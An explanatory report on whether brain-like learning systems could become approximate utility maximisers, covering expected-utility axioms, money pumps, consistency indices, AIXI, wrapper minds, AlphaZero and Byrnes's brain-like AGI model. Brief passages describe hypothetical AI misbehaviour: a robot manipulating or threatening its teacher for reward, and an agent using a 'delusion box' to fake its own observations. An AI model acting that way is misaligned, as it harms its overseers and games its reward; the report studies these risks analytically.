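# Can Approximate Utility Maximisers Be Learned by a Brain-Like System Rather Than Programmed?

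## What is an approximate utility maximiser?

A utility maximiser is an agent, human or artificial, that values every possible outcome on one consistent scale and always picks the option with the highest expected value on that scale. Economists and philosophers have long used the idea as a standard of rational choice. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of it in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its modern mathematical foundation in 1944. AI safety researchers also use it, mostly to model how a very capable artificial system might behave. No person or machine fits the model in every situation, so the more practical concept is the approximate utility maximiser, an agent whose choices come close, by a stated measure and over a stated range of situations, to those that maximise expected utility for one fixed utility function.

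Programmers could give an agent this consistency by writing a maximising rule into its source code. Or the agent could start without such a rule and learn to choose consistently, as people learn to distrust a gut feeling and do the calculation. This report is about brain-like systems, which have a built-in learning algorithm and a built-in reward function (the rule that scores what happens to the system and so drives its learning), but learn most of their world-model, values and ways of thinking during their lifetime. Whether such a system could become an approximate utility maximiser depends a good deal on what "approximate utility maximiser" means.

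### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either, and it is indifferent if it would as soon have one as the other. Most real choices are between uncertain prospects, which decision theorists model as lotteries: lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an act is then the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

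EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, the sum runs over every possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the act, and U(o) is the outcome's utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well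 as their order, which raises the question of where numbers that measure those gaps could come from.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Their answer was that the numbers come from preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences obey four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, gives them formally. In plain words:

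- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L₁ at least as much as L₂, and L₂ at least as much as L₃, also likes L₁ at least as much as L₃.
- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in the agent's ranking, some gamble between L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂ for sure.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

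Completeness is a stronger requirement than it may seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut and has no view on which she would prefer. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer singing if it came with a $100 bonus, whereas Jane still has no preference.

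The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Preferences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent.

To build the function by hand, one assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a *p* exists. This resolves the umbrella puzzle. For the first walker, with utilities 5, 0 and 10, carrying an umbrella is worth a 50 percent chance of the best outcome. For the second, with utilities 4, 2 and 8, it is worth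 only a 33 percent chance. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 40 percent chance of the best outcome, so the first walker carries it and the second does not.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change any decision, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect the weather.

### Two ways to break the axioms

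Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts. The agent then pays a second dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now holds A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss.

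Such preferences can each seem reasonable on their own. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic choosing among a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Dropping one rank for an extra $500 seems a bad deal to her, so she prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. Dropping two ranks for an extra $1,000 seems a good deal, so she prefers assistant to full. If a corrupt dean charges her $20 for each change of contract, three changes return her to her original offer and leave her $60 poorer.

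One objection is that an agent who foresees the whole scheme can avoid it by reasoning backwards. At the last trade she would give up B for A minus a fee, so accepting B at the second trade would leave her with A minus the fee, which she likes less than C. She therefore makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C. Gustafsson accepts the objection and changes the order of the offers. The agent again starts with A. The trader first offers her A minus a small fee. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses again, he offers C. If she refuses all three, she keeps A. She knows that she would take C over A at the last offer, and therefore B over C at the second. Her choice at the first offer is then between A minus the fee and B, and she prefers A minus the fee. Despite full foresight, she pays for what she could have kept for nothing. Such threats may or may not push a learner towards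 coherence, since an agent may never meet such a trader.

Violations of independence are subtler, and many people who commit them see nothing wrong on reflection. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
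| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B: why risk a certain million? Most also prefer D to C, since a 10 percent chance of $5 million looks better than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The last column is the same within each pair, so under independence it should make no difference. In algebra, preferring A to B requires

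0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U($0)

and preferring D to C requires the same inequality the other way round. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money satisfies both.

Decision theorists disagree about what to conclude. The statistician Leonard Savage held that the common pattern is a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that it is permissible, and that rational agents may give extra weight to how bad the worst cases are. Others keep expected utility and redescribe the outcomes. They say that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just getting nothing, because the person also feels regret. Option B then contains an outcome that option D does not, so the contradiction disappears. The philosopher John Broome pointed out that if we may always redescribe outcomes, we can excuse any preferences at all, and the axioms no longer rule anything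 out.

### What the label commits one to

People who call an agent a utility maximiser may mean that it computes expected utilities internally, multiplying probabilities by values and comparing the totals. They may mean only that its choices can be described as if it did. Or they may mean that it has one simple goal, such as amassing money, and subordinates everything else to that. None of these claims implies another.

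The umbrella case shows that an agent can choose as a maximiser would without computing expected utilities. A walker who follows the rule "take it if rain is more likely than not" makes the same choices as a maximiser with utilities 5, 0 and 10, at every probability of rain, without multiplying anything. Her rule stops working if she buys a heavier umbrella or if somebody offers her a raincoat. Conversely, a program with an arithmetic bug can compute expected utilities and still fail to choose as a maximiser would. A maximiser also doesn't need a simple goal, because the formula sets no limit on the complexity of the utility function, which can be an enormous list of unrelated likes and dislikes.

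Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the "as if" description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers also argue that any agent that can be represented as an expected utility maximiser with coherent beliefs can also be represented as a non-maximiser with incoherent beliefs, so we need a reason beyond the agent's choices to prefer the first representation. Some theorists hold that utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, and others that it is only a convenient summary of preferences. This difference matters for learning because a system could learn to make the right choices without learning anything like an internal utility function.

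The "as if" description also has a problem of its own, which is that with no restriction on the utility function it fits everything. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy, meaning a complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* an action, and define

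U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it would do anyway, and any other policy scores less, so it maximises this function perfectly. By this standard, a robot that constantly twitches is a utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Nobody can money-pump the twitching robot, because it has no preferences to exploit.

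Shah concludes that one cannot infer that an agent has goals, let alone dangerous ones, just because its behaviour fits some utility function. He grants that an agent which maximises an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple. The construction does not refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms are about lotteries over outcomes, and they constrain behaviour once someone has specified what the outcomes are. If an outcome can be a whole history of the universe, including the agent's own actions, an observer who sees only those actions cannot test whether the agent satisfies the axioms.

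The question of whether a system can learn to be a utility maximiser therefore makes sense only relative to a restricted class of utility functions. How tight the restriction should be is partly a judgement call. If utility may depend on anything, even the twitching robot counts as a utility maximiser. But an agent that cares about keeping promises looks irrational if utility may depend only on snapshots of the world, because keeping a promise and breaking it can leave the world in nearly the same state. Gustafsson proposes to count two outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other, and Broome's proposal is similar. Both proposals require a prior view about what is worth caring about, which we cannot get from a record of choices.

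Experimenters can avoid this problem more easily by fixing the list of outcomes (sums of money, baskets of goods, points in a game) before they see any choices, and requiring one function over that list to account for all the choices together. Even then, a function that gives every outcome the same value makes every choice optimal. Economists exclude such functions by considering only those on which the agent could always do slightly better, for instance by having a little more of some good. Evidence can then count against a claim that an agent is rational. For example, someone who makes the Allais choices fails the test if the outcomes are sums of money, but may pass it if "nothing, with regret" was on the list from the start.

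### How close is close?

"Approximate" needs a measure, and there are several in use that can disagree about the same agent.

Regret applies when the tester knows the utility function, as in a game with a score. It is the gap between the score an agent obtains and the score the best available policy would have obtained:

Regret = (expected utility of the best available policy) − (expected utility of the agent's policy)

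If the first walker leaves her umbrella at home, her expected regret is 5 − 4 = 1 per walk, or 100 over a hundred walks. Regret depends on which policies count as "available". A walker who knew each day's weather in advance would take the umbrella only on wet days and average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Always taking the umbrella has a regret of 2 compared with that policy, but zero regret compared with the best policy for someone who knows only the odds. Regret also depends on the units, since multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the regret by ten. A regret figure therefore means little without a benchmark, such as the score of an agent that chooses at random.

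If an agent's utility function is unknown, a tester can instead count how often the agent violates the axioms. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* by asking language models to choose between pairs of written scenarios from a set of 500. They then sampled the scenarios three at a time and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, which is a weaker condition than satisfying all four axioms. They test separately whether the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes.

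Counting violations of the axioms gives a preference cycle among three nearly equal options the same weight as one that would cause the agent serious losses. It can also mistake a change in taste for a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that the axioms constrain preferences at a single moment, while experiments often collect choices over a period, so a person who consistently follows the axioms can seem to violate them by wanting tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday.

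For choices under a budget, economists have a measure that takes account of size. It rests on a theorem by Sydney Afriat. Suppose a shopper faces different prices on different days, and we record what she buys. If she bought basket X when she could have afforded basket Y, she revealed that she likes X at least as much as Y, and we can link such comparisons into chains. Afriat proved that some utility function (of the non-constant kind just described) fits all her purchases if and only if the chains are consistent, meaning that whenever a chain ranks X at least as high as Y, X was not cheaper than Y on the day she bought Y.

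Most real purchase records fail this test, so Afriat added an index of how badly they fail. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, describes it as arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 a kilo and rice costs $2, and a shopper with $10 buys 3 kilos of apples and 3.5 of rice. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 3.5 kilos of apples and 3 of rice. Each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $9.50, so on Monday she revealed a preference for Monday's basket, and on Tuesday for Tuesday's. To compute the index, the analyst counts a comparison only if the rejected basket cost less than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and finds the largest *e* at which the contradictions vanish. Here it is 0.95, which means that the shopper's choices fit a single utility function if she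 is allowed to waste up to 5 percent of her budget.

Interpreting the index as a measure of waste is common but contested. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) describes it as measuring the fraction of the budget that a consumer misspends, and Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a version of this in which the agent spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. Federico Echenique, in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), calls the wasted-income interpretation questionable and shows that an agent can score better than another whose preferences are more stable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the index to machine-learning models, notes that it can equal 1 even for choices that fail Afriat's test, if the contradiction depends on a basket that cost exactly the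 whole budget.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes other indices. One is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with each other, so 0.941 means 94.1 percent of them. Another is the lowest cost of removing every cycle. Scores on all of these indices depend on how demanding the test was. If no two of a shopper's budget lines cross, she cannot contradict herself however she chooses, so we learn nothing about her from a perfect score. And where the goods are certain, Afriat's index does not test independence, so a person who makes the Allais choices could still score 1.

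### Designed and learned rationality

All these measures are based only on an agent's choices, so they can't be used to tell how the agent came to make them. Designed rationality is consistent choice produced by a decision rule that programmers wrote. Learned rationality is consistent choice produced by habits, models or procedures that the system acquired through training or experience. Even if programmers wrote the learning algorithm, the rationality counts as learned if the consistency came from what the system learned.

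The ability to add, for comparison, can be built in or learned. A pocket calculator adds correctly without practice because engineers built a procedure for addition into its circuits. A ten-year-old who adds correctly had to learn to count, memorise that 7 and 8 make 15, and be taught to carry. She may also have learned to write down a long column of figures instead of adding it in her head. The same standard of correctness applies to both, and mathematicians can state it in a few axioms. But what helps a child improve depends on what she can already do, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody would give her those axioms to improve her sums.

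A child and a calculator may give identical answers to a page of three-digit additions. An engineer can work out where the calculator will fail by looking at its design, which shows, for example, the longest number it can hold. The child's teacher has no design to look at, so she has to set more sums, including some in an unfamiliar layout, some hidden inside a story, and some when the child is tired. The child may also feel that a total is far too big and add the column up again.

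## Can utility maximisation be written directly into the source code?

Engineers can build addition into a calculator because they can write down the whole procedure. To build a utility maximiser the same way, programmers need a written procedure for choosing. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has sketched one as a five-step loop in a few lines of Python. For example, a program with a camera could use this loop to make the first walker's umbrella decision.

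1. Estimate the state of the world. The camera picks up dark clouds. If it rains on a third of days, and dark clouds come before 90 percent of rainy days and 30 percent of dry ones, then dark clouds precede rain on 30 percent of all days and a dry spell on 20 percent. The chance of rain is therefore 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.
2. Generate plans. There are two, taking the umbrella and leaving it.
3. Predict the results of each plan. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry, and leaving it brings a 60 percent chance of getting wet.
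4. Score the results with a fixed utility function, which here is a table of the first walker's three utilities. As before, taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4.
5. Carry out the plan with the highest score, and start again from the next observation.

Millidge calls such an agent a "wrapper mind" because the rest of the program wraps around a utility function that no experience can change. A programmer can also replace the utility function without changing the planner. If the new table gives 10 to getting wet and 0 to everything else, the other four steps work as before and the program leaves the umbrella at home.

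Step 4 was easy because the example has only three outcomes. A robot in the real world would need a score for any situation its planner might generate.

### AIXI

The best-known agent of this general kind exists only on paper. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal learner, one that starts with no knowledge of its environment and still makes the best possible use of its experience. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into one line. In each cycle *k*, the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ (such as a camera image) and a reward rₖ (a number). If the agent lives for *m* cycles, it chooses

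aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w

where *w* is the weight of the imagined history, found by adding up 2^(−ℓ(q)) for every computer program *q* that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits.

Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works, and shorter programs get more weight. Suppose two programs, 10 and 13 bits long, fit everything observed so far. The shorter one gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. If it predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward is 8/9. If the agent pulls the lever and gets nothing, the shorter program no longer fits and is dropped. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning to the end of the agent's life, where the agent chooses the best action at each of its turns and averages over the environment's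 possible responses.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Other agents may still do better in a particular environment.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program. Hutter described AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", which means that a machine could keep revising its answer until it settled on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the actions are not even limit-computable if AIXI's life has no fixed end. One obstacle is that it may be impossible to find out that two actions are exactly equally good, even though either would do. With a suitable definition of value, an agent that accepts any action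 within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. Much cruder approximations do run, and Hutter reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

### Does AIXI have a utility function?

Millidge gives AIXI as the standard example of a wrapper mind. A commenter under his post objected that AIXI has a reward channel instead of a utility function, though they allowed a decent chance that they were confused about this. AIXI's hypotheses predict future rewards along with observations, and it picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

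The literature on AIXI mostly supports the comment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that AIXI natively models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is initially uncertain about the reward function, among other things. One can still call the sum of the rewards a utility function if the outcomes are streams of inputs. But AIXI's definition omits the part that Millidge considers hard, scoring states of the world, so somebody else has to decide what earns a reward. In chess, the reward could be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a humanoid robot, Hutter suggests some mixture of battery level, bodily condition and a teacher's approval, and he notes that such a robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher.

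The commenter also thought that AIXI explores too little and can stay wrong forever about the rewards of actions it doesn't try. That does happen with some starting assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", a strong initial belief that any departure from a certain policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as the policy yields tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it, so the false belief is never corrected.

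Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over whole histories, partly because a goal that users can specify might be useful for AI alignment. Their extension raises the question of how to value a history that ends early, the answer to which is implicit in the reward version. In their example, an agent has two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and the second gives a reward of 2 but each time carries a 50 percent chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. If rewards are weighted by ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second and so on, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth 2/3. This calculation assigns zero to everything after the end. A designer who writes a utility function over histories and treats such endings as the agent's death has to decide whether zero is right.

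### Writing a function for paperclips

Millidge's main claim is that for a complex goal in a complex environment, nobody can write the function in step 4 in advance. His example, a standard one in AI safety, is an agent that aims to make as many paperclips as possible. The output of its utility function is easy to describe, since it is the number of paperclips in existence. The input is harder to describe, and he sees two options for it.

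The utility function could take the agent's observations as input and give high scores to those that look like a lot of paperclips. The programmers would then need to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the agent's sensors. Worse, paperclips out of sight would add no utility. The agent would lose utility whenever it turned away from its paperclips to make more, so it might spend its time staring at them. The function would also stop working if the agent replaced its camera with a better one.

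A utility function defined over observations has a further weakness, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) takes from earlier work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent feed itself any observations it likes. Suppose that honest work brings an average reward of 0.6 and the box, if it exists, brings 1. An agent that is 80 percent sure the box exists expects at least 0.8 from using it. The agent uses the box because it expects at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 from work, even if work brings the maximum reward of 1 when there is no box. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

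People mostly avoid both problems. Hibbard writes that his dogs are out of sight but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by his mental model of them. In Millidge's other option, the function likewise takes as input the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which can include paperclips in another room.

But the programmers have to write this function before the agent has learned anything. If the estimate is a long list of numbers that gain their meaning during training, the programmers don't know which numbers will stand for paperclips, or whether any will. If the agent will end up far more capable than the programmers, they would have to understand its concepts in advance. And if those concepts change as the agent learns, the function no longer refers to what it used to.

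de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example of such a change. Programmers tell an agent schooled in classical physics to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its utility function asks about the movement of things that may not appear in its new theory at all. AIXI sidesteps this because rewards keep arriving through the same channel whatever the agent believes, but de Blanc finds that unsatisfactory, since a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers want.

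### How strong is the argument?

Millidge says he cannot prove his claim, and there have been attempts to get round the difficulty. De Blanc's own attempt translates the old utility function into the new concepts automatically. He tested it on an agent in a corridor that can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost. Then it learns there are five. De Blanc's program tries to match the new cells with the old ones so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, it matched the ends with the ends and divided the middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The translated function gives 1 to the right end of the longer corridor and 0 to every other cell, as one would hope.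 De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Going from four cells to five is also a much smaller change than going from atoms to quantum fields.

Hibbard instead has the programmers write a description, which the agent matches to its world model after learning that model. His toy world has three on/off variables, two of which the agent can see. The utility function is 1 when the agent's guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. The variables cycle through seven states, with a 1 percent chance of disruption at each step. Hibbard argues that the agent would almost certainly learn this pattern in training and match the description to the right variable. It would then leave the delusion box alone, because faking its observations would make its guesses worse.

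Programmers can therefore write a utility function about things the agent hasn't learned yet, but they must know enough about the world to be sure that their description will fit exactly one thing in the agent's model. "The variable that is not observed" meets this condition in a world of three variables. Hibbard's more realistic example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. He assumes that some algorithm will find John Smith and his health in the agent's model, and points to research on recognising people and objects. If that algorithm has learned from examples, part of the utility function is also learned, as Millidge replies in a footnote.

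*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further than Millidge, arguing that the values of living things come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that no single utility function can capture them. If this is right, learning a utility function wouldn't capture them either. But complexity alone doesn't rule out a single utility function. The preferences themselves would have to violate the axioms.

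Another commenter under Millidge's post identified a more important limit on his argument, pointing out that decisions which maximise any utility function, however strange, are coherent. If a hand-written paperclip function breaks, the agent will probably go on maximising something, such as the number of paperclip-like images on its camera. Millidge also accepts that people could build wrapper minds with badly specified functions. His argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that programmers can write an agent that maximises what they had in mind, but no reason to doubt that they can write a maximiser.

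### Chess and Go

Hibbard divides environments into those the programmers know completely, those they know in part and those they don't know at all. They know the physical world only in part, but they know chess and Go completely. The rules of these games define a win, and an agent that gets better at playing never discovers that the pieces the rules describe don't exist. Programmers can therefore write the utility of a finished game in one line: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

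With unlimited computing power, this would be enough, since a program could follow every possible line of play to its end. Real programs have to stop much earlier and estimate how good an unfinished position is.

In Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people wrote the function that estimated how good a position was. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe an evaluation function with over 8,000 features, such as trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety, each with an adjustable weight. An earlier version with about 6,400 features had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team was satisfied with the search and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, adding features to address specific weaknesses those games had exposed. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, examining 126 million positions a second on average in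 its longer searches.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a neural network to evaluate positions. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with no human knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For any position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a number *v*, which estimates the final score. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a position that leads to a win 30 percent of the time, a draw 60 percent and a loss 10 percent should get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The network starts with random settings. The program plays both sides of a game using a search algorithm written by the programmers, which uses the network's outputs to decide which lines of play to examine. When the game ends with score *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce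 (z − v)² and to bring its move probabilities closer to the choices the search arrived at, which improves later searches.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading program with a handwritten evaluation function. It later played 100 games against Stockfish without losing, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware and searched differently, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of learned evaluation. But Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024, and the program now relies on neural networks.

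Even where programmers can write the utility function, learning the estimates that guide the search has been worthwhile. These estimates form a value function, which isn't guaranteed to be as consistent as the utility function it approximates. For instance, a position's true value equals its value after the best move, but nothing forces a network's estimates to agree. In chess, one can check an estimate by playing the game out and scoring the result with the one-line rule, but a goal like human health has no such rule. What AlphaZero learned was also specific to each game. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

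### Three arrangements

Calling a maximiser "built-in" may mean that its code guarantees it picks the plan it scores highest, that people can read its goal in the code, that experience cannot change the goal, or that programmers could attach the same planner to a different goal. Which of these are true depends on whether programmers wrote the search, the utility function, both or neither. AlphaZero belongs in the middle row of the table only when it scores unfinished games, because programmers wrote the rule that scores finished ones.

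| Arrangement | Example | Picks the plan it scores highest? | Goal readable in the code? | Goal safe from change by experience? | Same planner usable for other goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and utility both programmed | The umbrella program; Deep Blue | Yes, among the plans it examines | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new function accepts the planner's predictions |
| Search programmed, utility learned | A planner with a learned utility function, as Millidge expects; AlphaZero in mid-game | Yes, by its learned scores | No | Only once learning stops | Yes, but each goal needs its own training |
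| Both learned | A person who has learned to do the sum before deciding | Only as far as tests show | No | No | Not necessarily, since planner and goal may be entangled |

AIXI belongs partly in each of the first two rows, because its rule for adding up rewards is fixed but it has to learn what brings them. The guarantee in the middle row can also do harm, since a planner that reliably picks the highest-scoring plan will pick plans that the learned function overrates. A brain-like system that became a maximiser by learning to calculate would be in the bottom row, because its code would contain its reward function but not its values or its way of comparing plans, which it would have learned.

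## What does a brain-like system start with, and what does it learn?

A system that learns its values and its way of comparing plans still needs some code to start from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, tries to work out what that code would contain by asking what evolution built into the human brain. His introductory series of posts, which he revised in 2026, covers the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and think on the same principles as the brain. Nobody has built such a system. Byrnes presents his account of the brain as his current view and doesn't claim a consensus among neuroscientists. He also leaves out some of his thoughts on the brain's learning algorithm because he doesn't want to help anyone build such an AGI before they know how to make it safe.

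### Two subsystems

In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (2026), the second post in the series, Byrnes proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume starts out producing outputs that help no more often than chance, and becomes useful only by learning during the person's lifetime. He calls this part the learning subsystem. It consists mainly of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum (a group of structures beneath it) and the cerebellum at the back. He compares it to a neural network with random settings and to a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody writes to it.

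The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Evolution fixed most of its circuitry, and it works from birth. Some of it runs reflexes. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. The steering subsystem also supplies the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. According to Byrnes, squirrels and people have similar learning algorithms, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

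The steering subsystem can't directly reward a concept like "having many descendants", because the genome, like Millidge's programmers, can't specify in advance where a learned concept will be stored. The hypothalamus and brainstem therefore reward things that their own, cruder senses can detect, such as sweetness and warmth.

If programmers copied this arrangement, they would write some components and leave the system to learn the others.

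| Component | What it does, or an example | In the source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules | Determine how experience changes the system's connections | Yes |
| Inference rules | Determine what the system outputs now, given what it has learned | Yes |
| Architecture | Determines which parts connect to each other and to the inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as how fast each part learns | Yes |
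| Reward function | Scores what happens to the system | Yes |
| Concepts | "Debt", "football", "soy sauce" | No |
| Plans | Walking to the bus to get lunch in town | No |
| Desires | Wanting to get out of debt | No |
| Habits of thought | Trying a certain method on a certain kind of maths problem | No |

The written components may be very complicated. Byrnes says even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch, though he doubts there are so many. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. But no entry marked "yes" requires the system's choices to be consistent with each other.

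The same behaviour can also be built in at first and learned later. Byrnes thinks that an AGI would need a built-in drive for curiosity early on, when it knows nothing. Once it is capable and trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it could do without the drive, because it would have learned that looking for surprises helps with inventing things. He calls this learned curiosity a metacognitive heuristic, meaning a rule of thumb about one's own thinking.

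### How a thought acquires value

Rewards often come long after the choices that led to them. The standard way for a learner to bridge the gap is temporal-difference learning, in which it compares its estimate at one moment with its estimate a moment later:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

- V(now) is the learned value of the present situation, an estimate of the reward still to come.
- V(next) is the learned value of the situation that follows.
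- r is the reward that arrives between the two.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(now). The fraction is called the learning rate.

Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold downstairs, thinking of putting on a cosy sweater, and walking upstairs for thirty seconds to get it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "I'm going to get my sweater" has value 2 and "I'm pulling my sweater on" has value 10. Climbing the stairs brings no reward, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going to get the sweater rises from 2 to 2.7. If the value of pulling it on stays at 10, repetition brings the value of going to get it close to 9, where the error is zero. If the sweater is in the wash one day, V(next) is about 0, the error is negative, and the value of going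 to get it falls.

In textbooks, V usually applies to states of the environment, such as positions in a game. In Byrnes's model it applies to thoughts, by which he means whatever someone is seeing, remembering, imagining or planning. As someone climbs the stairs to get a sweater, the view keeps changing, but the idea of getting the sweater stays in mind. The learner can therefore pass credit from the pleasure of the sweater to the idea in one step, without working back through the climb a tenth of a second at a time.

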